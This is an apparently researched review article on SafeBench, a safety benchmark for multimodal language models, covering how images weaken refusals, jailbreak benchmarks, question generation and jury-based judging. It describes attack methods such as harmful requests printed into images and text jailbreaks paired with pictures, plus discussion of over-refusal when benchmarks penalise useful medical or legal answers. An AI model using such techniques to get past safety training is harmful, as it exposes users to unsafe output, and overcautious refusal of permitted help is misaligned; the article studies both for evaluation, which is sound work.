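# SafeBench: an automated safety evaluation framework for multimodal large language models

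## Safety tests for multimodal models before SafeBench

SafeBench is a safety test for multimodal large language models (multimodal models for short), AI models that accept images, and sometimes sound, as well as text. It measures how often a model gives a harmful answer to a harmful request. Ying, Liu and colleagues, most of them at Beihang University in China, introduced it in an October 2024 preprint, *SafeBench*, and Ying and colleagues (2026) published a revised version in the *International Journal of Computer Vision*. The test consists of 2,300 query pairs, each combining a harmful text question with a matching image, and a panel of five language models that discuss each answer before judging it.

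### How an image can weaken a refusal

Most multimodal models have three parts, as Gong, Ran and colleagues explain in *FigStep* (2023). An image encoder turns a picture into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its content. A connector converts these into the kind of embeddings a language model uses for words. The backbone, a text-only language model that is usually ready-made, reads the converted image with the user's text and writes the answer. The open-source model LLaVA-1.5, for example, joins an image encoder called CLIP to the language model Vicuna. Its developers left the encoder unchanged and trained the connector and Vicuna further. The developers of MiniGPT-4, another open-source model, trained only the connector.

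Refusals come mainly from the backbone. Its developers train it on text to decline requests for things like malware or hate speech, but the teams that attach an encoder to it often release the result without a thorough safety check. Training the connector gives a picture of a weapon roughly the same meaning as the word "weapon", but doesn't ensure that the picture will trigger the same refusal. Gong and colleagues looked for this gap in three models by comparing the embeddings of harmless and forbidden questions, both as plain text and as images of text. In LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, the embeddings of the two kinds of question were well separated for text but overlapped for images. In CogVLM, they overlapped in both forms. The researchers suspect this is because CogVLM mixes image and text processing more closely, so their explanation may not cover every design.

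Liu, Zhu and colleagues found in *MM-SafetyBench* (2023) that an ordinary picture can have a similar effect. They put 300 harmful questions to LLaVA-1.5, each once with a related image and once with an unrelated one. With unrelated images, the model gave unsafe answers to about 5.1% of the questions on illegal activity and 2.3% of those on hate speech. Related images raised these rates significantly. Liu and colleagues suggest that a related image activates the image-handling part of the model, which has had no safety training, while the response to an unrelated image still comes mainly from the language model. The rates fit this hypothesis but do not test it directly.

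### The tests available by autumn 2024

Three large sets of harmful questions for multimodal models existed when SafeBench appeared. All three use attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of test questions that a model answers unsafely, so a lower ASR means a safer model. They differ in where the questions came from, what the images show, and who or what judges whether an answer is unsafe.

For MM-SafetyBench, Liu and colleagues took 13 categories from the usage policies of OpenAI and of Meta's Llama 2, and used OpenAI's model GPT-4 to write questions for each. They removed near-duplicates and any question that GPT-4 answered precisely, which left 1,680. For each question, they made three images from its key phrase: a picture from the image generator Stable Diffusion, the phrase as printed text, and a combination of the two. They tested 12 models on the resulting 5,040 pairs of text and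 image.

Printed phrases raised the ASR far more than generated pictures did. The smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 had an average ASR of 41.0% on text alone, 45.4% with generated pictures and 71.5% with printed phrases. For the larger version, pictures added only 0.6 points. Results also differed widely between categories. On political topics and on legal, financial and health advice, LLaVA-1.5 already had an ASR between 79% and 97% without an image, partly because Liu and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe if it expressed a political opinion or gave professional advice without a disclaimer and a warning. On illegal activity, where few would dispute the harm, the smaller model's ASR rose from about 5% on text alone to 79% with printed phrases.

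Liu and colleagues also noticed that some models scored well on ASR because they misread the image or gave off-topic answers, not because they recognised a harmful request. They therefore added a refusal rate, the share of answers that begin by declining. None of the models they tested had both a low ASR and a high refusal rate.

Gong and colleagues released FigStep in the same month, November 2023. GPT-4 again wrote the questions from the OpenAI and Llama 2 policies, but this set is smaller, with 500 questions in 10 categories, each checked manually to confirm that it broke the rules. The images contain only written words, which carry the harmful request, while the accompanying text is harmless. Across six open-source models, the average ASR rose from 44.8% for the plain text questions to 82.5% for the image versions. For a version of MiniGPT-4 built on Llama 2, whose developers had put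 much work into safety training, it rose from 23.8% to 82.6%. These counts are generous because Gong and colleagues tried every question five times and scored a success if any try produced a forbidden answer.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *JailBreakV*, built the third set to test whether jailbreaks (inputs designed to get past a model's safety training) that work on text-only models also work on multimodal ones. They first gathered 2,000 harmful questions in 16 categories from eight sources, including older question sets, their own writing and GPT output, and removed machine-written questions that were too close in meaning to ones they already had. From the 2,000 questions, they built the 28,000 test cases of JailBreakV-28K. Of these cases, 20,000 pair a text jailbreak with one of four kinds of image, and the other 8,000 use the image methods of FigStep and MM-SafetyBench.

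The text jailbreaks had an average attack success rate of 50.5% on ten open-source models, and the rate changed little whether the image was blank, random noise, a photograph or a generated picture on the topic. The image methods were much less successful, and none exceeded about 30% on any model. An image can weaken a refusal, but a multimodal model also inherits its backbone's weaknesses on text. A test of the combined system has to separate these two effects, and few of the early figures separate them.

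| Test | Questions | Categories | Test cases | Models tested | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 1,680 | 13 | 5,040 | 12 | GPT-4 |
| FigStep | 500 | 10 | 500 | 6 | People |
| JailBreakV-28K | 2,000 | 16 | 28,000 | 10 | Llama Guard |
| SafeBench | 2,300 | 23 | 2,300 | 21 | Five language models |

There were also smaller tests, including one listed by Ying and colleagues with 167 questions, used to check whether a model answers unsafely when a harmless text and a harmless image are combined. *SafeMT* (2025), a test of longer conversations, still takes part of its material from the older MM-SafetyBench and JailBreakV-28K.

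### Other things called SafeBench

At least three other projects have used the name SafeBench. Xu, Ding and colleagues' *SafeBench* (2022) tests self-driving software on the driving simulator Carla. Its 8 types of dangerous traffic situation and 2,352 scenarios are easy to confuse with the multimodal test's 8 broad categories and 2,300 query pairs. Gong and colleagues gave the name to the 500 questions they released with FigStep. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, used it for a prize competition for new safety benchmarks that took entries from March 2024 to February 2025. According to *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, an issue of the center's newsletter, eight winners shared $250,000, and JailBreakV took one of the second prizes of $20,000. Ying and colleagues' SafeBench is not among the eight. In later papers on multimodal models, the counts show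 which set is meant. *Con Instruction* (2025) uses 500 questions in 10 topics, which is the FigStep set. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) and *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) describe 2,300 pairs in 23 risk scenarios, which is Ying and colleagues' set. Some summaries merge the two, so it helps to check the counts and the cited authors before comparing "SafeBench" scores.

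### Five ways of judging an answer

A multimodal model replies in free text, so a person or a program must judge whether the reply is harmful. Ying and colleagues sort the older methods into five groups. The simplest is to search the reply for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". This is fast, but it ignores context, and no list covers every way a model may decline. A reply that apologises and then complies would pass as safe. Online services that score text for toxicity do better on hate speech, which most of them were built to catch. They miss much other harmful content because it can be politely worded, as instructions for fraud can be.

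Another option is a classifier, a language model further trained to sort replies into safe and unsafe. Luo and colleagues used Llama Guard, a classifier built on a small version of Llama 2. Its accuracy is limited by its training examples and the underlying model. Many researchers instead send the question and the reply to a single strong general model, usually GPT-4, with grading instructions. Ying and colleagues object that such a model has its own biases and sometimes produces plausible but false reasoning. But when Liu and colleagues checked this method, three engineers reviewed answers by hand and found GPT-4's grades about as good as their own.

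The last method is human review. Ying and colleagues grant that human judgments are of high quality, but point out that they are expensive and that reviewers differ in culture and outlook. FigStep shows how much work this method can take. Gong and colleagues distrusted the automatic judges of the time, so they read 66,000 replies themselves.

Published results for the same attack on the same model vary widely with the choice of test. Gong and colleagues report an ASR of 88.2% for FigStep on the larger LLaVA-1.5, with five tries per question. Luo and colleagues used FigStep at its default settings on the same model and report 15.5%. The number of tries explains little of this gap, because Gong and colleagues reached 82% with a single try on a sample of 50 questions. The two papers also used different questions and different judges, and their results do not allow these two effects to be separated.

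The gap is even wider for health advice. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 has an ASR of about 91% on health questions in MM-SafetyBench when they are asked without an image or a jailbreak, but 1.7% in JailBreakV-28K, where every question comes with a jailbreak. The rule for what counts as unsafe probably explains most of this gap, since medical advice without a disclaimer counts as unsafe in MM-SafetyBench.

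### The case for a new test

Ying and colleagues had two complaints about these earlier tests. The first was that the questions were too narrow and too weak. Researchers had mostly taken their risk categories by hand from the policies of OpenAI or Meta, which may omit risks those companies did not think of and which other developers need not follow. A single language model had then often written the questions, which made them somewhat less varied and less harmful. Ying and colleagues also criticized the images. A picture made from one key phrase loses most of the question's content, and an image of printed words tests whether a model can read more than whether it understands what it sees.

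Much of this holds for MM-SafetyBench and FigStep, which both relied on GPT-4 and the same two policies. It fits JailBreakV-28K less well. Luo and colleagues drew on eight sources, and their question set scored 0.12 on their own measure of similarity between questions, compared with 0.20 for FigStep's (lower means more varied). SafeBench's advantage in coverage also depends on how one counts categories, because its 23 are sub-categories within 8 broad ones. In MM-SafetyBench, printed words raised LLaVA-1.5's failure rate the most. A test without them may measure visual understanding better, but it doesn't test the most effective known image method.

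The second complaint is that the judging was unreliable, and the conflicting figures for LLaVA-1.5 give it some support. Ying and colleagues responded to both complaints by replacing the single model with several. They used ten language models to help draw up the categories and questions, and five to judge the answers.

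## How the questions, images and recordings were made

### The risk categories

Ying and colleagues first asked ten language models what kinds of request they usually refuse, with examples and reasons. The ten were Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o mini, Grok-2 mini, DBRX, Mixtral and five smaller open models that later also served as the judges. The researchers extracted risk categories from the replies, combined them with the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI and Meta, removed duplicates and separated risks that overlapped. The resulting list has 8 categories and 23 sub-categories. They give no rule for merging or splitting categories, so another team could get a different list from the same replies.

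| Category | Sub-categories |
|---|---|
| Consultation | Medical advice, legal advice, investment advice |
| Confidential information | Personal privacy, trade confidentiality |
| Cybersecurity | Penetration testing, vulnerability exploitation, malware generation, hardware security |
| Ethics | Bioethics, social ethics |
| Illegal activities | Pornographic content, fraud, intellectual property infringement, child abuse, other illegal activities |
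| Violence | Physical harm, psychological harm |
| Inappropriate speech | Hate speech, defamation |
| Inappropriate opinions | Political opinions, religious opinions, bias |

Asking models what they refuse may fill gaps in company policies, but it also makes the models' refusal patterns part of SafeBench's definition of risk. If the models of 2024 refused too many requests about a topic, the definition includes that bias.

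Some of the sub-categories cover questions that many people ask for good reasons. A careful answer to a medical, legal or investment question can be useful, but Ying and colleagues include these topics because a model lacks a professional's qualifications and may mislead the user. They also write that models should avoid detailed discussion of social ethics and should not favour any political opinion. These five sub-categories make up 500 of the 2,300 query pairs. Ying and colleagues also include penetration testing, which they describe as unauthorised access, although companies often hire specialists to attack their own systems and find the weak points. A model that gives sensible answers on such topics may score as less safe than one that always declines to answer.

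### Writing and selecting the questions

The models then wrote 1,000 questions for each sub-category, or 23,000 in all. The standard instruction asked for 100 questions on one topic, so each of the ten models presumably wrote 100 per sub-category. Some models refused, so the researchers used simple jailbreaks.

Next, GPT-4o scored every question from 1 to 10 on three criteria. Feasibility is whether anyone could carry out or answer the request, so a plan that relies on mind control scores low. Harmfulness is how much damage could result. For example, whether schools should ban bullying is a neutral question, even though it touches on violence. Applicability is whether the question makes sense for a multimodal model. For example, it doesn't make sense to ask a model about its personal experiences. The three scores counted equally, and SafeBench kept the 100 questions with the highest totals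 in each sub-category. The scores below are invented examples.

| Question | Feasibility | Harmfulness | Applicability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 9 | 26 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 10 | 24 |
| C | 3 | 10 | 8 | 21 |

If the hundredth-best total in the sub-category is 23, A and B stay and C drops out. B stays even though GPT-4o rated it as fairly harmless, because its other two scores make up for this. Ying and colleagues mention no minimum score for harmfulness. The lack of one could matter most in the milder sub-categories, where few questions are very harmful. Quality scores did differ between categories, by up to 2.7 points between consultation and violence.

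The method also relies on a single model at one stage, a weakness that Ying and colleagues criticised in earlier tests. Ten models wrote the questions, but GPT-4o alone chose which tenth to keep. It scored each question separately, and the researchers describe no step for removing near-duplicates. They acknowledge that 100 questions per sub-category may not cover the variety of real harmful requests. They also left out some extreme cases, such as malicious requests about national leaders, for legal and ethical reasons.

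SafeBench has no harmless questions as controls. A model that refused every request would get a perfect ASR of 0%, so the test cannot reveal over-refusal (declining harmless requests). *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes two tests that can. MOSSBench measures over-refusal directly, while MSSBench pairs the same request with a safe scene and an unsafe one, so a model has to help in one case and hold back in the other.

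### Matching an image to each question

Ying and colleagues used a loop of three models to make each image from the whole question rather than from a key phrase. Gemma-2-9B, a small language model from Google, reads the question and describes a scene that illustrates it. The researchers instructed it to point to the danger without graphic detail. Stable Diffusion 3 then draws the scene, and GLM-4V-9B, a multimodal model, judges whether the picture's meaning is closely related to the question. If it isn't, GLM-4V-9B suggests changes, Stable Diffusion 3 draws a new image from them, and GLM-4V-9B checks again.

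Suppose a question concerned art forgery. Gemma-2-9B might describe a painter copying a famous portrait. If the first image showed only a painter at an easel, GLM-4V-9B might suggest adding the original portrait beside the copy.

Ying and colleagues mention no limit on the number of rounds and no human check of the finished images. SafeBench's images therefore depend heavily on the judgment of GLM-4V-9B, which is also one of the models that SafeBench tests. Hu and colleagues, who used a similar loop for their own test, stopped after three rounds and reviewed the final pairs by hand.

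### The recordings and the public files

Ying and colleagues used Parler-TTS, a text-to-speech system that takes a text and a description of the speaker, to make a male and a female recording of every question. Researchers can use the two recordings to check whether a model responds differently to the same words in another voice. Each of the 2,300 questions therefore exists as a text, an image and two recordings, which makes 9,200 items in total. Few models at the time could process speech together with other input, and Ying and colleagues name the lack of tests on such combinations as a limitation.

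The dataset is public on the hosting site Hugging Face, under the account Zonghao2025. The code is on GitHub, but the preprint gives the account as safebench-mm and the project page gives it as NY1024. The journal version has the same number of sub-categories and pairs as the preprint.

### Are the questions better than earlier ones?

Ying and colleagues compared SafeBench's questions with those of MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailBreakV-28K. The four sets share five topics: illegal activity, hate speech, physical harm, fraud and health advice. FigStep has only 50 questions per topic, so they randomly sampled 50 per topic from each set and scored them for feasibility, harmfulness and applicability. SafeBench scored highest on all three, by up to 1.3 points.

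The same criteria decided which questions entered SafeBench. The researchers kept the best-scoring tenth of a large pool, while the other sets went through no such filter, so part of SafeBench's lead comes from the selection. The comparison shows that the filter worked as intended, but it is much weaker evidence that the questions are better at exposing unsafe models.

Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) provide a more independent check in *Automated Safety Benchmarking*. They built VLSafetyBencher, an automated system for making safety tests, and compared its output with SafeBench and four other sets. SafeBench's questions drew the fewest unsafe answers, with an average ASR of 22.8%, compared with 29% to 39% for the other sets. But they separated the models fairly well, with a gap of 54.3 points between the safest and the least safe model, second only to VLSafetyBencher's 70.0. The low ASR is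 not necessarily a fault, since SafeBench asks its questions plainly and VLSafetyBencher adds jailbreaks. SafeBench also scored 82.1 for variety, close to the best score of 83.1, so the lack of a check for near-duplicates seems to have done little harm.

Zhu and colleagues then replaced the weakest items in SafeBench. Replacing 20% of them raised the average ASR to 26.9% and the gap between models to 56.8 points, and replacing half raised these figures to 31.8% and 59.7 points. This result has the same flaw as the comparison by Ying and colleagues, because Zhu and colleagues picked the new items partly for how harmful they were and how well they separated models. Still, the result suggests that many of SafeBench's questions add little to a comparison of models.

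### When the text alone gives the harm away

Hu and colleagues raise a more basic objection to tests of this kind: if the text of a question is already harmful, a model can refuse it without looking at the image. They call this visual safety information leakage, because the text reveals the risk shown in the image. By their definition, it occurs when a safety judge J rates a text T and an image I together as unsafe and also rates the text alone as unsafe, so J(T, I) = J(T).

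They looked for this in four older sets, including FigStep's questions and JailBreakV-28K's plain questions. (Their figures for "SafeBench" refer to FigStep's set.) With a version of Llama Guard as the judge, less than 1% of the pairs in each set were unsafe with their image but safe without it. With GPT-4o as the judge, the share was as high as 5%.

Hu and colleagues trained the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 on 3,000 text examples without images. Its share of safe answers to FigStep's questions rose from 50.6% to 96.4%, close to the 99.2% they measured after training on text and images together. A model can therefore do very well on a test like FigStep without learning anything about dangerous images.

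VLSBench is a test of 2,241 image-text pairs in which the text is harmless and only the image makes the danger clear. For instance, a request for tips on doing "this" faster is innocent beside a photo of someone knitting, but not beside one of a burglar picking a lock. LLaVA-1.5 gave safe answers to only 14.0% of the questions after text-only training and 21.3% after training on text and images. GPT-4o reached 21.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 49.8%. These rates are low partly because an answer counts as safe only if the model refuses or warns the user.

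Hu and colleagues did not test Ying and colleagues' SafeBench, but their argument applies to its design. Each text is a complete harmful question, and the image illustrates it. GLM-4V-9B checked only whether the two matched, not whether a model needs the image to detect the harm. Ying and colleagues did find that models gave more unsafe answers to the same text when the image was relevant than when it was irrelevant. SafeBench can therefore be used to test whether an image makes a model less likely to refuse, but it is poorly suited to testing whether a model detects harm that appears only when text and image are combined.

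Later work supports the objection. Zhu and colleagues designed their questions to make models combine the text and the image, and in a manual check, 140 of 150 sampled questions fitted this design. When they removed this step from their system, the average ASR fell from 39.2% to 33.3%, probably because models could spot the harm in the text. *Video-SafetyBench* (2025) extends the idea to video, and its harmless questions paired with videos drew unsafe answers 67.2% of the time on average.

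### Ageing and leaks into training data

A fixed public test also becomes less useful over time. Developers train models on web text that may include the test questions, and a model trained on them may score well without being safer. SafeBench has been public since October 2024, so this could affect any model trained after that.

In *SDEval*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this by generating new variants of existing questions. Their system can replace words with synonyms, rephrase a sentence, add typing errors or mix languages. It can also redraw an image, change its style, add an object to it or move text into it. An automated check then confirms that the new version keeps the original meaning.

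They applied two of these changes, word replacement and FigStep's printed text, to VLSBench and to another safety test, MLLMGuard. All 17 models answered less safely on both. On MLLMGuard, the share of fully safe and responsible answers fell from 40.4% to 24.7% for GPT-4o and from 56.4% to 51.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. The drops on VLSBench were mostly smaller. For example, GPT-4o's share of safe answers fell from 58.5% to 52.8%.

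Wang and colleagues interpret these drops as a sign that the original questions had leaked into the models' training data, but the changes also made the questions harder to handle safely. When they tested each change separately on the open model InternVL-Chat-V1.5, printed text, a known jailbreak, caused the largest drop, from 40.2% fully safe answers to 17.1%. Asking for a step-by-step answer lowered the rate by 9 points, even though the question itself stayed the same. To detect leaked questions, researchers would need new versions that are as hard as the originals. Wang and colleagues did not test SafeBench, so their results give no direct evidence that its questions have leaked.

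Scores can go out of date even when the questions stay the same. Hu and colleagues found that 21.4% of GPT-4o's answers on the original VLSBench were safe, but Wang and colleagues found that 58.5% were. The two papers give identical scores for LLaVA-1.5, so OpenAI may have updated GPT-4o between the two tests.

Replacing questions regularly would reduce the risk of leaks, and automation makes this easier. Zhu and colleagues' system took about a week to build a new test and cost $1.34 in fees for outside models, not counting the team's own 16 graphics processors. But each replacement makes new scores harder to compare with old ones unless researchers retest the older models.

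## How five language models judge an answer

Ying and colleagues call their judging method the jury deliberation protocol. Five language models act as jurors. Each assesses an answer, reads the others' opinions and may then change its own. The jurors are Llama-3-8B from Meta, Gemma-2-9B from Google, InternLM2-Chat-7B from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Qwen-7B-Chat from Alibaba and GLM-4-9B-Chat from Zhipu AI. All five are open models with seven to nine billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which was small even in 2024.

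### The four stages

The method first gives each juror a persona: a wise elder, a middle-aged person concerned with justice, a perceptive career woman, a compassionate counsellor or a blunt business professional. The researchers hoped a mix of personas would reduce bias. They report no test without them, so it is unclear how much the personas help.

Each juror then assesses the answer alone. It receives the question, the answer and a list of seven points to check, such as whether the answer reveals private information or encourages violence. It is told to reason step by step and to return a ruling (safe or unsafe), a safety rating from 1 to 5 (5 is safest) and its reasons. Some points concern an answer's topic more than its harm. One is whether the answer touches on controversial questions in bioethics, so a juror that applied it literally would rule a balanced account of the arguments about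 euthanasia unsafe.

The jurors are not shown the image, because all five read only text. This matters little if the answer itself describes something harmful. But if the answer is only that the second tool in the picture would work best, the jurors cannot identify that tool.

Next, each juror reads the rulings, ratings and reasons of the other four, and can change any part of its own assessment. After this single round of discussion, the majority decides the ruling, and the average of the five ratings becomes the answer's rating. The juror playing the wise elder also writes a summary of the reasons.

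Suppose the tested model is asked how to make a painter's forged signature pass inspection. It declines to help with forgery but then explains in detail what experts look for in a signature. The jurors might respond as follows.

| Persona | First ruling | First rating | Final ruling | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wise elder | Safe | 4 | Unsafe | 3 |
| Person concerned with justice | Unsafe | 2 | Unsafe | 2 |
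| Career woman | Safe | 4 | Safe | 4 |
| Counsellor | Safe | 3 | Unsafe | 2 |
| Business professional | Unsafe | 2 | Unsafe | 2 |

At first, three of the five models rate the answer safe because it opens with a refusal, so a vote without discussion would have passed it. The elder and the counsellor switch their ratings to unsafe after reading that the rest of the answer would help a forger. The final vote is four to one for unsafe, and the average rating falls from 3.0 to 2.6.

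Judging each answer takes 11 model responses: five first assessments, five revised ones and a summary. Judging a model on all 2,300 query pairs therefore takes 25,300 responses, compared with 2,300 for a single judge. The full test was so slow that Ying and colleagues ran most of their side experiments on MiniBench, a sample of 500 pairs with 50 from each of 10 sub-categories.

### Earlier panels of judges

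Panels of language-model judges are older than SafeBench, though Ying and colleagues write that they pioneered this method and repeat the claim in the abstract of the journal version. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) cites two earlier examples. Verga and colleagues' *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) used a panel to reduce models' tendency to favour their own writing, and in Li and colleagues' *PRD*, first posted in 2023, the judges discuss their assessments. Chan and colleagues' *ChatEval* (2023) also had judges debate.

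These papers dealt with the general quality of answers. For safety, Fan Liu and colleagues released *JailJudge*, which uses several cooperating models to judge answers to jailbreaks, in the same month as the SafeBench preprint. SafeBench is therefore at most the first safety test of multimodal models to use a jury of models that discuss answers.

### From verdicts to scores

SafeBench turns the jury's verdicts into two scores. The ASR uses only the rulings, and counts an answer as unsafe if most of the jurors do. The safety risk index (SRI) uses the ratings to reflect how serious the unsafe answers are. Despite the index's name, a higher SRI means a safer model. If one model gives detailed instructions for building a bomb and another only names a book on the subject, both answers may count as unsafe, but the instructions should lower the SRI more.

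The preprint's description of the SRI is inconsistent. In the main text, the threat score runs from 0 to 5, but the jurors are told to give a safety rating from 1 to 5. The formula averages this score over all answers and multiplies by 100. Ratings from 1 to 5 would therefore give a result between 100 and 500, but Ying and colleagues describe a scale from 0 to 100.

The published figures fit a different formula:

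SRI = average rating × 20

The SRI appears to be the average rating multiplied by 20. The researchers report 80 SRI scores for single sub-categories in their tests of three speech models on MiniBench. Each score is presumably based on 50 answers, and all are multiples of 0.4, such as 74.8 or 81.2. If the ratings are whole numbers, raising one of the 50 by a point raises the average by 0.02, which becomes 0.4 when multiplied by 20. Stretching the ratings from 1 to 5 over a scale from 0 to 100 would mean multiplying by 25, which gives steps of 0.5 and does not fit the reported scores.

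This is an inference, since Ying and colleagues do not state the formula. If it is right, the lowest possible SRI is 20, and a model whose answers all got the middle rating of 3 would score 60. The steps of 0.4 also suggest that each answer's final rating was a whole number. An average of five ratings can be a fraction, such as the 2.6 in the forgery case, so the researchers may have rounded the averages.

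### Agreement with people

To check the jury, Ying and colleagues asked five volunteers to label answers to MiniBench and compared these labels with the jury's rulings. They used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the two sides agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each side assigned labels at random but used each label as often as it actually does. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

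For example, suppose the jury and the volunteers each label 60 of 200 answers unsafe, and their labels match on 190 of the 200. Then p_o is 0.95. By chance, both would label 9% of answers unsafe (0.3 × 0.3) and 49% safe (0.7 × 0.7), so p_e is 0.58. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.88. A judge that labeled every answer safe would agree with the volunteers 70% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

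The jury's kappa with the volunteers was 0.89, the highest of the methods that Ying and colleagues compared. If people found about 30% of the answers unsafe, the jury and the volunteers disagreed on roughly one answer in 20. This is a strong result for such small models. However, the researchers do not report which models wrote the answers, how they combined the five volunteers' labels, or how often the volunteers agreed with one another. Without that last figure, it is hard to tell how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the jury and how much from unclear cases.

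The result may also depend on how easy the answers were to judge. SafeBench asks its questions plainly, and a plain question often gets either a clear refusal or clear help. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on harder material: 11,100 answers with human labels, most of them to jailbreaks. GPT-4o as a single judge reached a kappa of 0.76, while Llama Guard 3, a newer version of the classifier used for JailBreakV-28K, scored about 0. The two studies used different answers and labels, so their kappas are not directly comparable. But SafeBench's jury may well be less accurate on answers to jailbreaks, which its researchers added to the questions in one experiment.

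### Does the discussion help?

Ying and colleagues measured the effect of the discussion by comparing each juror's ruling with the jury's final verdict. Before the discussion, agreement with the verdict, measured by kappa, averaged 0.37 and was highest for Gemma-2-9B, at 0.45. After the discussion, agreement was higher for all five jurors and averaged 0.61.

This shows only that the jurors converged, though the researchers take it as a sign that the discussion makes the evaluation more reliable. The final verdict is the majority of the jurors' revised rulings, so any move towards a common view raises this kappa, even if that view is wrong. If two jurors correctly called an answer unsafe and then gave in to three who were mistaken, agreement would be perfect but the verdict would be wrong.

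The figures and the human labels together suggest that the jury is better than its members. The final verdict was close to the volunteers' view, but the jurors' first rulings were often far from the final verdict. If both comparisons used the same answers, most jurors would have agreed with the volunteers much less than the jury did.

Part of that gain probably comes from voting alone. Suppose people find 30% of the answers unsafe, and each juror judges about 70% of both the safe and the unsafe ones correctly. Each juror's kappa with people is then about 0.36, close to the jurors' average before the discussion. If the jurors make their mistakes independently, a majority of five is right about 84% of the time, which raises kappa to about 0.63 without any discussion. Real jurors share some mistakes, so the gain from voting would be smaller. The discussion may account for the rest of the rise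 to 0.89. Testing that directly would require comparing a plain vote of the first rulings with the volunteers' labels, and Ying and colleagues do not mention such a comparison in discussing their results.

Lin and colleagues did compare judging with and without debate against human labels, but their design was different. In their system, one copy of a model looks for safety problems in the answer, another defends it, and a third decides. All three address the same five aspects of safety, which the system selects for each case. The results with Qwen3-14B in every role were as follows.

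| Rounds of debate | Kappa with human labels | Cost per 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | $1.24 |
| 1 | 0.70 | $2.87 |
| 2 | 0.71 | $3.60 |
| 3 | 0.73 | $4.13 |
| 4 | 0.73 | $4.36 |
| 5 | 0.72 | $4.66 |

Most of the gain came from the first round, which fits SafeBench's choice of a single round. But the version without debate uses one judge instead of five voters, so this experiment does not separate the effect of discussion from the effect of voting either. The design of the exchange also matters, since JailJudge, run on the same model, reached only 0.55, slightly below a single judge with no debate.

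Stronger judges may not need a discussion stage. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested models that produce images as well as text, and averaged the verdicts of three judges that accept images: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-nano and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. On a subset of the answers, the judges' average risk ratings correlated at 0.96 with the average ratings of three people. The judges also agreed so closely with one another that Lee and colleagues consider a single judge sufficient.

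That correlation is not comparable to SafeBench's kappa of 0.89. A judge that rated every answer exactly one point too high would correlate perfectly with people, but could still put many answers on the wrong side of the line between safe and unsafe. Averaging also changes what ASR means. If two of five jurors call an answer unsafe, the answer adds nothing to SafeBench's ASR, but averaging would count it as 0.4 of an unsafe answer.

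### Biases that jurors share

A majority vote cancels out mistakes only if the jurors make different ones. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 language models, including the SafeBench juror Llama-3-8B, for biases that could affect a whole panel. They used 2,303 pairs of answers to safety-related requests, and people had labeled the safer answer in each pair.

In one experiment, the researchers showed each judge two copies of the same answer, one with an apology added at the start. The judge should have called a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy almost every time, and Llama-3-8B favoured it by 48 percentage points. In a more realistic experiment, they compared answers from two different models and added apologies to all of one model's answers. This raised that model's share of wins by up to 15 points, and by 12 points with Llama-3-8B as the judge. Swapping the order of the two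 answers shifted the results by up to 29 points.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant then formed three juries that decided by majority vote. The most robust jury had only three members, chosen partly for their opposing biases. It was much less sensitive than most single judges, but apologies and answer order still affected it. The juries agreed with people on 70% to 71% of the pairs, no more than the best single judge. Agreement with people was also a poor guide to robustness, because a judge can match human labels by treating an apology as a sign of safety if most of the safe answers contain one.

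SafeBench's jurors rate one answer at a time, so the order of two answers cannot affect their ratings. An apology in an answer could still influence the jurors, especially when a model apologises and then complies, as in the forgery case. Ying and colleagues chose five popular open models and do not report checking whether these models have opposing biases. But their instructions do include specific questions about the content and step-by-step reasoning, both of which Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest might help. A simple test of whether these measures are enough would be to add apologies to answers that the jury has already ruled unsafe.

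Jurors may also be biased towards answers from related models. None of the five jurors is among the tested models, but several are closely related to some of them.

| Model family or developer | Wrote or selected questions | Judges answers | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B | Bunny-v1.1 (built on Llama-3-8B) |
| Google | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash |
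| InternLM2 | InternLM2-Chat-7B | InternLM2-Chat-7B | InternVL (built on InternLM2-20B) |
| Qwen | Qwen-7B-Chat | Qwen-7B-Chat | Qwen-VL-Chat, two Qwen2-VL models, MiniCPM-V 2.6 |
| GLM | GLM-4-9B-Chat | GLM-4-9B-Chat | GLM-4V-9B |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o | None | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | None | Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

Ying and colleagues do not test for such favouritism. The other four jurors limit how much one biased juror can affect the verdict, but that juror could persuade them during the discussion. The researchers could check for this by having the answers judged again without the related juror, although a jury of four can tie.

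Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *OutSafe-Bench*, criticise SafeBench for using the same popular models to judge every task without showing that they judge well. For their own test, they measured how accurately candidate models classified safe and unsafe text in Chinese and English, and kept the best five as jurors: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Ernie 4.0. The jurors do not discuss the answers. The final score is the average of their scores, weighted in proportion to each juror's measured accuracy.

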